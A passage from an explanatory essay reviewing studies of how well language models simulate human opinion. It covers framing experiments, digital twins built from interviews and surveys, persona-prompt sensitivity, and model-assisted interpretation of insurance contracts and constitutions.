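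A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether it would react like them. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with the human majority on only 35% of the dilemmas, but its reactions to descriptions of suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. The researchers could also make models more or less sensitive to context by altering their internal activations, which could correct an overreaction if its size is known.

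### A famous experiment, named and disguised

Sometimes a model reproduces a human reaction because its training data describes the experiment. The best-known example of framing involves a disease that threatens 600 people. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other group gets the same choice described in deaths, between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. In the original study, 28% chose the gamble under the first wording and 78% under the second.

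*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) found a weaker version of this effect in GPT-3, which chose the gamble 45% and 74% of the time, averaged over several versions of the odds. But GPT-3 may have memorised the textbook result.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these possibilities with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Bose told the model in half of the prompts that it was taking part in a framing study, and presented the choice as a routine task in the other half. Bose used two scenarios, the disease problem and an invented logistics failure with the same structure, and measured how much more often the model chose the certain option when the wording was about gains than when it was about losses. For people, the difference is about 0.50.

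When the prompt did not name the experiment, the difference was only 0.02 in both scenarios, because the model chose the certain option almost every time regardless of the wording. Naming the experiment raised the difference to 0.62 for the disease and 0.79 for the logistics failure. Someone who ran only the version that named the experiment would have concluded that the model shares a human bias.

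If the model had been repeating the published percentages, the effect should have been larger for the disease. Recall is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show that the model was simulating a person. It may have learned the general pattern that subjects in framing experiments take sure gains and gamble on losses, then followed it once it was told what kind of experiment this was. Bose has not yet tested prompts that name the wrong experiment, which would help to distinguish these explanations. His result also comes from one model and a single pair of scenarios.

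His other experiments make the script more plausible. In a classic test of conformity, people judge the length of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group without a label but did so 83% of the time with one, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B's results looked more like recall. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as cooperative, it conformed in 46% of trials with the original lines but only 4% with invented symbols.

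In the named framing experiment, one sentence in the persona prompt reversed the effect, to −0.32 for the disease and −0.46 for the logistics failure. The sentence described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. It didn't mention risk, but the model may have treated it as an instruction to reverse the experiment's expected result.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) raises a similar concern about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. A prompt that only names the problem may trigger a stock response learned in training, so the study also tests a version that describes the situation without the name. If an enforcer mentioned in its query that it was reconstructing the founders' intent, the model's answer could likewise reflect what people usually write about founders' intent more than anything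 in the record.

Removing the label does not guarantee a more human answer, as the 0.02 result shows. The training that turns raw models into assistants may be part of the reason, since it already seemed to make Llama 2 respond less like people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study that found this problem grows with each model generation.

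### Why the size of a reaction matters

Suppose an agreement allows a measure if most of the people it covers would have supported it. Suppose also that 60% of them would have, and that their opinions follow a bell curve. If a hostile introduction to the question shifts their opinions by 0.10 standard deviations, as the senator's arguments did on average, support falls to about 56% and the measure passes. If it shifts simulated opinions by 0.64, support falls to about 35%. With the richer personas, where the shift was 0.39, support falls to about 45%. Both simulations shift opinion in the right direction, but so far that the measure wrongly fails.

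Framing changes the verdict when it shifts opinion past the threshold. If a simulation exaggerates these shifts sixfold, framing can change the verdict in cases up to six times as far from the threshold. Whoever writes the question therefore has far more influence over the simulated signatories than they would over the real ones.

Simulated effects can't be reliably corrected just by shrinking them, as Hewitt and colleagues did, because the right correction varies too much between models and experiments. In the senator experiment, matching people's effect would mean dividing by 6.3 for Qwen and 4.4 for Gemma. In the disguised disease problem, it would mean multiplying gpt-oss-120B's effect by 25. Working out the correction for another model requires human answers under both framings, and signatories who have died can't provide them.

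*This human study did not involve human subjects* discusses a more modest use of simulations, in which researchers rely on them only for comparisons, such as which of several interventions would work best. Even then, the ranking is less precise than it looks. An enforcer could use such a ranking to guess which of two readings the signatories would have preferred, but not whether they would have accepted either one.

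## Digital twins of named individuals

The simulated people who overreacted to the senator's arguments consisted of little more than an age, a race, a party and a few other facts. An enforcer might have years of a signatory's letters, votes and conversations, and a doctor trying to work out what an unconscious patient would choose may also have a long history to draw on. The hope behind digital twins is that, with enough of this material, a model will answer as the individual would and not just as someone of that general type.

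### Two hours of conversation

The best evidence for this hope comes from *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story, family, work and views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

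The researchers built several twins of each person. One had the interview transcript in its persona prompt, another had the person's survey and personality answers, and a third had both. For comparison, they also built a simulation from age, gender, race and political ideology alone. They always removed an answer from a twin's prompt before asking the twin to predict it.

When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer to 79.5% of the questions, so Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by its person's own consistency. With GPT-4o, the interview twins chose the same option as the person 65.7% of the time, for a normalised score of 83%. The survey twins scored 82%, the twins with both sources 86%, and the demographic simulations 74%. An earlier version of the paper reported 85% for the interview twins. The later version leaves out 27 survey questions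 that closely resembled interview questions, which may explain the drop.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues published new results with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below divides each figure by 79.5.

| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 87% |
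| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the individual, already gets a normalised score of 75% (top row), so the useful part of the scale runs from 75 to 100. The demographic simulations score barely above 75%. The interview twins close half the gap between 75% and the person's own consistency (100%), and the twins with both sources close two-thirds of it.

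That substantial gain does seem to be about the individual. For 200 of the participants, Park and colleagues also had the model answer with no information about anyone. The demographic simulations agreed with these generic answers 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. The twins with both sources agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

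Much of the gain did not require the full two-hour interview. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. Reducing the transcript to bullet points lowered it to 68.7%, so the content of the interview mattered more than the person's way of speaking. In the interviews, people stated their answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring their answers to about four in ten.

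The twins did much worse at predicting what people would do with money at stake. In games about sharing money with a stranger or choosing whether to cooperate, none of the prompted simulations was more accurate than assuming everyone would make the average choice. The twins also favoured the most profitable choice more than real people did. An interview may capture what people value without showing how they act when they have to give something up. These errors matter for an agreement between rivals, where the question is often how much a signatory would have given up to keep the other side cooperating.

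The overreaction described in the last section was also smaller in the twins with both sources, but it did not disappear. Across the five experiments, these twins overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for the demographic simulations.

After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour.

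### A longer record and a worse result

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave their twins an even longer record, made up of each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and other traits. A total of 1,784 of these people took part across 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

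The studies measured 164 outcomes, most of them on a scale, so Peng and colleagues scored how close each twin came:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Another measure, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's on each outcome, shows how well the twins distinguish people who score high from those who score low.

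| Persona prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 could easily be due to chance. A twin given hundreds of answers about a person came essentially no closer to what that person said than a twin given only their age, religion, party and similar details.

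The correlation improved even though accuracy did not. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are still each one point off but put the two people in the right order. An enforcer with twins like these might correctly identify which of two signatories would have been more reluctant, but still be wrong about whether that signatory would have refused.

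The full twins' answers were also much closer to those of the demographic simulations (an average gap of 13% of the scale) than to those of the people themselves (25%). But when Park and colleagues ran a similar test on their own twins, the twins with both sources agreed slightly more often with the person than with a demographic simulation.

### Why both results can be right

The two teams disagree partly because they report their scores differently. A normalised score looks high because guessing the most common answer already earns most of it, while Peng and colleagues' comparison with simpler prompts makes the record seem to add little. Reporting can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because when the results are reported in the same way, Park and colleagues' latest twins still gain 12 percentage points over demographics and Peng and colleagues' twins gain almost nothing.

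The choice of questions probably explains much of the rest. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed Peng and colleagues' data and three other datasets by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's particular view on this question + noise

For example, a negotiator may have a general tendency to be accommodating but a particular view on fishing rights that they won't compromise on. To separate stable views from noise, Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer, 6% of the remaining variation was general tendency, 55% was particular views and 39% was noise. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the particular views.

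Most of the accuracy that such studies report therefore comes from predicting what people in general say. The average answer of the other participants predicted individuals better than the language model did in all four datasets, including one that contained Argyle and colleagues' original GPT-3 predictions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the average is only available if real people have answered the question, but it shows how a twin can score well while capturing little that is specific to its person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, within limits.

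How much of a person's particular views a twin recovers depends heavily on the subject. The twins recovered about a quarter of those views on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions, even though people's views on those questions were nearly as stable. This is somewhat encouraging for an enforcer, whose questions will often resemble policy questions. But Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, so it is too early to conclude that twins predict political views well.

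Park and colleagues tested their twins mostly on attitudes that a long interview is likely to touch on, and their survey twins had seen the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about things that a personality test reveals little about. The records contained so little about those answers that even a conventional statistical model, trained on the same records and on up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted, stayed below a correlation of 0.29.

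But the twins also did not use some of the available information. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the records, again using other people's answers, and it explained two to three times as much of the difference between individuals as the twins did. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1 on Peng and colleagues' studies. Further training on people's answers made the twins' answers as varied as real ones in that dataset, but it made the twins worse at predicting who would give which answer.

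### Choosing what goes into the persona prompt

A twin's answer can depend on which facts about the person the prompt includes, as well as on wording and option order, which also affect other simulated respondents. Suchecki and Florès built their 14,000 European respondents from prompts that listed each person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and how much they cared about 21 values such as tradition, freedom and nature. These 31 facts explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers, but produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers, depending on the model.

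The models relied most on whichever fact about the person was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was about worry over climate change, how much the person cared about nature accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers that the persona prompt could predict. When it was about whether the government should reduce income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67%. Among real people, that belief accounted for only 14%, and the country they lived in mattered most. Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who forms an opinion from a few clues. Such a judge would assume that someone who believes in equality favours redistribution, but many real people believe in equality without favouring redistribution.

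They then withheld the three most influential facts for each question and ran 1,000 of the simulations again. About half of the persona prompt's effect disappeared, and a few of the remaining facts influenced the model more. A user could not tell from the answers that an important fact was missing, because the simulated person still gave a definite opinion, now based on something else.

Suppose a signatory spent her career defending national sovereignty and also cared deeply about preventing accidents. The enforcer must decide whether she would have accepted surprise inspections. A summary that mentions her speeches on sovereignty but omits her work on accidents would probably lead the model to predict that she would refuse. The opposite selection would probably lead it to predict that she would consent, though both summaries could be accurate. When the record is too large to fit into a prompt,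 a person or program has to choose what to include, and choosing the passages that seem most relevant to the question will tend to favor the facts that the model already overweights.

Adding more facts does not reliably help. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models up to eight demographic facts about real Americans and asked the models 31 questions from the World Values Survey. Compared with a prompt without personal facts, exact matches fell from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and rose from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Results for most questions hardly changed, but a few changed a lot, and the largest shifts tended to be in small groups. For the four farm owners in the sample, the added facts raised Qwen's accuracy from 34% to 40% and lowered Llama's from 41% to 39%. Four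 people are too few to support any conclusion about farm owners, but an agreement may also have four or fewer signatories.

Larger models have shown similarly mixed results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tested how well twins predict the differences between supporters of rival parties, and found that a richer free-text description helped some models and hurt others. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in finding that simulations fail. In one, Verasight added voting history and an opinion on tariffs to each person's description, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Predictions of how people would vote in the 2026 congressional elections improved, but predictions of whether they approved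 of Donald Trump got worse.

Park and colleagues tried several versions of their prompt on 64 participants and found no difference in average accuracy.

### Questions that nobody has polled

In Verasight's final experiment, Morris and colleagues created 1,000 simulated Americans from census records and gave each one political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 survey interviews. None was the twin of any one real person. The simulated answers were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points on voting intention for Congress and 2.1 on approval of Trump, about as accurate as repeating a real poll. Errors were largest on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training (12.8 points), and on a question about the federal budget (11.0 points).

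Morris and colleagues explain that party, ideology and past vote almost completely predict people's answers to the questions the simulation did well on. Pollsters have also published thousands of results on Trump's approval, which the model may have learned from. The simulation had little information to use when an answer depended on recent news or unsettled opinions, and giving it live news did not help.

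Pew Research Center, which doesn't have Verasight's commercial interest, reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to build twins of people who had answered three of its surveys, with extended profiles of each person. Over nearly 300 questions, the twins' overall results were off by an average of 12 points. For instance, 3% of the twins answered that they had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 25% of the real respondents.

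Digital twins can give wrong answers even to a much-polled question if opinion has changed. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), Trump's approval fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins put it at 46% both times. Their estimates were close for Democrats. Among Republicans, whose approval had dropped to 69% by April, the estimate stayed at 88%, which looks more like a stereotype of a Republican than a prediction about the Republicans surveyed.

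The signatories' case differs in that an enforcer wants to know what they would have thought when they signed, so it does not have to track how their opinions have changed since. But it does have to predict how they would have reacted to facts they never encountered, which may also be missing from the model's training data. Someone has to explain those facts in the prompt, and the way they are explained is another way framing can affect the prediction.

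Success on familiar questions is weak evidence that a twin can do this. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins tend to stick with a default option, as people do. The twins showed the effect strongly in a well-known published experiment but did not show it in a newly designed one. The General Social Survey is also familiar material, since its results are probably well represented in training data. A well-known signatory's published positions may be well represented too.

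A counterfactual judgment also lacks the most useful evidence, which is the person's own earlier answer to the same question. In Ahn and colleagues' data, that answer recovered 58% of the person's particular view, compared with about 10% for a twin built from everything else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's plan to talk through edge cases with the founders would therefore help most in situations that closely resemble the ones discussed. In a situation that nobody foresaw, the enforcer would have to rely on a general description of the person, and the answer could depend on which facts someone chose to include.

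## Insurance disputes: asking a model what a contract means

Courts often reconstruct people's intentions from much less information than a two-hour interview provides. The contract may be the only good evidence of what the parties agreed, and the dispute may concern something they never wrote down. Asking the parties directly helps little, because by then each side has a financial stake in the answer. Some lawyers and judges have therefore tried asking a language model.

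### The case for asking

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made the best-known case for using models to interpret contracts. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), they argue that models let courts cheaply and accurately estimate what the parties intended and fill gaps in their agreements. One of their examples comes from the lawsuits that followed Hurricane Katrina. Insurance policies in New Orleans excluded damage from "flood", and policyholders argued that the word did not cover water released by human negligence. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, among other sources, and ruled that the word covered floods whatever their cause. Critics replied that the court had simply sided with business.

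Arbel and Hoffman tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what phrases mean. Related phrases get similar lists. They measured how far the exclusion clause was from various other phrases, and found that "heavy rainfall" was close to it and "tears of joy" was far away. The distances did not separate natural floods from man-made ones, and Arbel and Hoffman took this as support for the court. Because the results were fragile, they combined ten models, and they warned that a sensible result is not necessarily correct. Much of their argument for the method is that it costs little, since anyone can rerun the calculation.

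In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. A contractor had installed a ground-level trampoline in a customer's backyard, and the customer sued him for negligence. The contractor's insurance policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it. One dictionary's definition required landscaping to be natural and another's required an aesthetic purpose, and neither matched Newsom's own sense of the word. ChatGPT's definition, which included changes to land for practical purposes, matched it better. Scher (2025) explains in *Beyond Words* that the answer did not decide the case, because the contractor had stated in his insurance application that he did not work on playground equipment.

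Newsom reasoned that models are trained on everything from novels to comment threads, so they should be able to predict how ordinary people use words. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three chatbots, ten times each, what "physically restrained" means. The definitions varied slightly but always required bodily contact or a physical device. The court held, and Newsom agreed, that a robber had physically restrained a cashier by pointing a gun at him. Because Newsom repeated the same question, his test could not show whether a different question would have produced a different definition.

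### Ordinary meaning and intent

The ordinary meaning of a contract is how typical readers understand its words, which can differ from what the parties intended. In a well-known case, a Swiss buyer and a New York seller disagreed about whether "chicken" meant only young birds or also older ones fit for stewing. A survey of English speakers could show how most people use the word, but not what the buyer and seller meant by it.

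A judgment about what a signatory would have wanted concerns intent, whereas Newsom asked about ordinary meaning. Arbel and Hoffman presented the flood example as a step towards the parties' intent, but it too was in effect about ordinary meaning, because the distance between two phrases reflects how people in general use them. The distinction also matters for constitutions, whose drafters may have meant something that the public of their day did not read in the text.

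Most experiments test ordinary meaning, because researchers can check it by asking people. Scher instead compared GPT-4 Turbo with judges. He asked the model whether the disputed text was ambiguous in eight federal appeals cases, and its answer differed from the court's in half of them. That is no better than chance, but eight cases is a very small sample, and judges themselves differ over how unclear a text must be before they call it ambiguous.

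### One question in nine forms

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of ordinary meaning. They took 138 short scenarios, based on real insurance policies, from an earlier study in which 1,338 American adults had judged whether the policyholder was covered. In one scenario, a car policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS device. Each scenario had about 30 human judgments.

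The researchers gave every scenario to 15 models in nine phrasings. All nine asked how ordinary English speakers would understand the disputed word, and then whether the policyholder was covered. The table uses the landscaping case, slightly shortened.

| Phrasing | What "yes" or "A" means |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Covered |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | Not covered |
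| Do you agree that John is covered? | Covered |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Covered |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | Covered |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | Not covered |

Rephrasing the question changed the verdict between "covered" and "not covered" in 2,061 of the 2,070 pairs of model and scenario (15 models, 138 scenarios). GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only 5 of the 138 scenarios. Changing "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" moved the share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points in the chat version of Llama 70B.

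The figure of 2,061 somewhat overstates the problem, because some of the smaller models' answers barely depended on the scenario. Asked the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those gave it in all 138. As the table shows, a model that always answered "yes" and always picked A would split five to four on every scenario. The smallest Llama chat model split five to four on 129 of them. This bias towards certain words or letters reveals little about how a more capable model reads a contract.

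GPT-4 gave the same verdict for all nine phrasings in only five of the 138 scenarios, but for at least seven of the nine in 125. A judge who tried every phrasing and followed the majority would usually have had a clear verdict, though a lawyer could nearly always have found at least one phrasing that produced a favourable answer.

Some of the phrasings are also hard for people, and even a careful human might answer "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" incorrectly. Four phrasings produced 67% of the verdicts that went against a model's own majority. Three of them ask in a roundabout way whether the model agrees or disagrees, but the fourth is the plain list that puts "John is covered" first. Without these four, the verdicts were still unanimous in only 33% of cases, so confusing grammar explains only part of the inconsistency.

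The human participants answered only one version of the question, with "yes", "no" and "can't decide" as the options, so the study doesn't show how much of the remaining sensitivity people would share. It is hard to believe that people's answers would move by 46 points if they were asked whether they agree that someone is not covered, but the study didn't test this.

The human answers allow a test of accuracy. GPT-4 did best with the plain yes-or-no question, where its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation between scenarios in how many people answered "covered". Purushothama and colleagues used those probabilities to predict the majority's verdict and were right 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". Their method favors the model, because they used the human answers to decide how high its probability had to be to count as "covered". But with about 30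 judgments per scenario, the margin of error is about 18 points either way when people are evenly divided, so some of the majorities that GPT-4 missed may be due to sampling error.

Other misses are clear. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". Whoever writes a prompt chooses which words to emphasise, and this one asked GPT-4 to consider how people would understand "internal source", which the tub certainly is. People seem to have decided against coverage because paint isn't water.

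Purushothama and colleagues describe Eric Martínez's study of real US cases, in which GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority 83% of the time when that majority was clear. They think an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of such a tool, but Martínez concluded that models track the public's reading at least as well as courts do. His comparison is fair if the aim is ordinary meaning and the only alternative is a judge's intuition. A survey would be better than either, though slower and more expensive.

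### What newer models change

The models in this test are old, and most had little training beyond learning to predict text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument depends on the amount of text that models are trained on. The results are good evidence against that argument, though only weak evidence about the models a court would use now.

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider followed up in 2026 with GPT-5 and new human judgments. According to Purushothama and colleagues, rewording had relatively little effect on GPT-5's verdicts when it reasoned before answering, but those verdicts still did not match people's closely. Better reasoning would explain both results. A model that works through the double negatives will give the same verdict each time, but that may be a careful analyst's verdict, while ordinary meaning depends on what typical readers think.

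*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, such as how long the government may detain an immigrant. The models' answers tended to be within the range of human judgment. They were significantly higher or lower than people's on 19 questions, though the difference was extreme on only four. They were also more uniform than people's and seemed to lean towards governments and corporations. That lean would matter in an insurance dispute, where one side is usually a corporation. Rewording the question would not reveal it if the answers to every version leaned the same way.

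Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found a similar mix of success and error. The models reproduced several patterns in lay judgment, including people's tendency to hold others to the literal terms of a contract. But like the models in the senator experiment, they often made the effects larger or smaller than they are in people.

Consistency has improved but is not complete. For *Generative Gap Filling*, a study of commercial contracts, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) asked models in one session whether the first party should win a dispute and in another whether the second party should. The two answers were compatible about 85% of the time; in the remaining disputes, the verdict depended on which party the question named. Purushothama and colleagues cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which commercial reasoning models sometimes gave different answers to an identical prompt asking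 which side should win a case. Noise may therefore be a bigger problem in close legal cases than it was in the European survey data.

### Prompt shopping

Critics have long accused judges of dictionary shopping, or choosing whichever dictionary supports the result they already favour. The equivalent for models is prompt shopping, which means rewording a query until the model gives the answer one wants. Prompt shopping is harder to detect because prompts, unlike dictionaries, are unlimited in number, and there is no record of the unsuccessful ones unless someone keeps a log.

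A model's reading of a contract is less reliable if rewording the question often changes the answer. Jonathan Choi tested for this in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and recorded how the probabilities of the two possible answers changed. He concluded that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to phrasing. Purushothama and colleagues note that some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a few of the shifts may be reasonable responses to a different question.

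Arbel and Hoffman replied that courts care about the verdict, and that a probability can move a long way without changing it. They used Choi's figures to work out how often GPT-4.1's verdict would change across paraphrases. In two of the five disputes, it would change in at most 1.8% and 3.0% of paraphrases, and in a third, in between 2% and 9%. In the other two, the ranges were 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%. They added that all five disputes came from the most contested kind of appeal, so verdicts in everyday disputes should be more stable.

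The reply is persuasive about accidental variation. A judge who wrote one honest question about either of the two most stable disputes would almost certainly get the usual verdict. It is less reassuring about a lawyer who is looking for an exception. Suppose a share p of all paraphrases reverses the verdict and the lawyer tries k of them at random. The chance of finding at least one reversal is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

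A program can run 50 prompts in minutes. If each prompt has a 3% chance of success, at least one of the 50 will succeed up to 78% of the time. If each has a 28% chance, at least one of five will succeed about 81% of the time.

The best defence also differs between these disputes. When 97% of paraphrases produce the same answer and the lawyer's prompt produces another, the other side can show this by running a few hundred paraphrases of its own. When the answers split almost evenly, the majority depends on which paraphrases someone includes, so each side can assemble a set that supports its reading.

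Arbel and Hoffman also compare models with people. In another part of Choi's study, models and people judged questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The models' answers differed from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 points, and a typical individual's differed by 21 to 23. So a model was about as good a guide to public opinion as one person picked at random. But Newsom wanted the model to represent the public as a whole. A judge could cut the typical error to about 4 points by averaging the answers of 30 random people, but averaging 30 answers from the same model would not remove an error it makes every time.

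They propose treating a model's output as evidence that each side can contest. A party that relies on a model would have to disclose the model, its settings and the exact prompt, and the opponent could run a competing query. Parties could also name a model in the contract, as they already choose which country's law applies, and even specify how to query it. This would prevent anyone from choosing whichever model favors their side after a dispute arises. But the contract could not settle how to describe the dispute to the model, because nobody can describe an unforeseen event in advance. The remedy also depends on an opponent with the means and motive to object, and an enforcer that picks its own phrasing might not face one.

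### Hiding a clause to test for intent

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that a model that gave the same verdict under every phrasing would close only one of two gaps. The reliability gap is that small changes to the prompt or the system can reverse the answer. The epistemic gap is that even a perfectly stable answer may measure the wrong thing. They compare relying on such an answer to estimating the temperature of the sun by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. A large, careful survey would give a very stable figure, but it would still measure what people believe about the sun.

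They also argue that fluent output makes the second gap easy to overlook. Readers normally trust a judge's opinion because it reports the reasoning that led from the sources to the conclusion. A model can produce equally persuasive text without such reasoning, so its persuasiveness is not evidence that the conclusion is right. They believe no experiment can check the conclusion directly, because there is no accessible record of the correct legal meaning.

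*Generative Gap Filling* partly answers that last point. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict what it provided. The hidden clause records what the parties wanted, so this method comes closer to testing intent than any of the studies above.

One contract was between a rapper and a booking agency. In the test dispute, the rapper slips and injures himself before a concert, which is cancelled, and the agency still wants its commission. Readers saw four possible outcomes and the contract with one clause hidden. That clause gave the agency its full commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Two other contracts covered a lawyer's fee and a supply of bottles.

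| Reader | Correct outcome, average over three contracts |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Members of the public | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six models, with the contract | 88% |
| The same models, with only its title | 68% |

The models beat the lawyers comfortably, though the human participants were answering a long and tiring online survey. In a second test, on 119 recent contracts, the models were right 87% of the time. Two of the models had known training cutoff dates, and most of the contracts were too new to be in their training data. Those two models did just as well on the new contracts as on the older ones, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

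The last row of the table matters most for judging intent. A random guess scores 25%, so the models beat chance by 63 points with the full contract and by 43 with only the title. About two-thirds of that gain therefore came from knowing what such contracts usually provide. The digital twins had a similar weakness, since most of their accuracy came from predicting what people in general would answer.

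The contract did help, sometimes a lot. Without it, accuracy on the rapper's contract fell almost to chance because the terms were unusual. But the models were much weaker on unusual terms in general. On the 119 contracts, they were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the legal or commercial norm and about 60% of the time when it went against the norm. These figures are approximate because a model sorted the clauses. All six models got the same five clauses wrong, and each of those clauses reversed the usual rule. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence about a clause that departs from the norm.

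Models could also reach the correct verdict without working out the clause. For the bottle contract, Arbel and Hoffman then asked what price the buyer would have to pay. In all 84 runs where a model had correctly answered that the buyer must pay, it chose the wrong price, usually the one stated elsewhere in the contract.

Part of the models' success came from the description of the dispute. In a development set of 60 agreements, they picked the right winner 76% of the time from the description alone, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the contract raised this only to 82%. Arbel and Hoffman described the disputes in neutral terms, but in a real case each side would want to write its own description. If the models rely this heavily on the description, a slanted one could affect the verdict more than the contract does.

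A hidden clause also differs from a real gap because the parties had agreed on an answer and written it down, and the rest of the contract may contain traces of that agreement. Parties sometimes leave a gap because they could not agree, and Arbel and Hoffman accept that there is then no shared intention to recover. Rivals who sign a lasting compromise are likely to leave many such gaps. A model will also have few comparable agreements from which to learn what is normal, so the 60% for unusual terms is probably a better guide to their case than the 88%.

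## Asking what past generations would have held

The parties to a contract are usually still alive when a court interprets it, even if they no longer agree about what they meant. But nobody who ratified the original US Constitution can testify about what they meant, and judges apply it to disputes that its authors never imagined. An enforcer would face the same problem a few generations after an agreement was signed.

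Researchers have tried to simulate people from the past either by instructing a modern model to read the old text using a particular method, or by training a model only on writing from the period so that later ideas don't influence it.

### Two disputes and four sets of instructions

Originalists believe each part of the Constitution still means what it meant when it became law. In the most common version, they look for the original public meaning, which is what the words would have conveyed to people at the time, whatever the drafters privately intended. Living constitutionalists believe its meaning can develop as society changes. The International Court of Justice faced a similar choice when it decided whether "commerce" on the San Juan River covered tourists.

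The law professors Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), tested the effect of making this choice in the prompt. In 2024, they asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models of the time, to decide two disputes the Supreme Court had recently decided. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability (the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb) are unconstitutional. The other was whether the Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, its 2003 decision allowing universities to consider race in admissions. The Court had upheld an abortion ban in 2022 and ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

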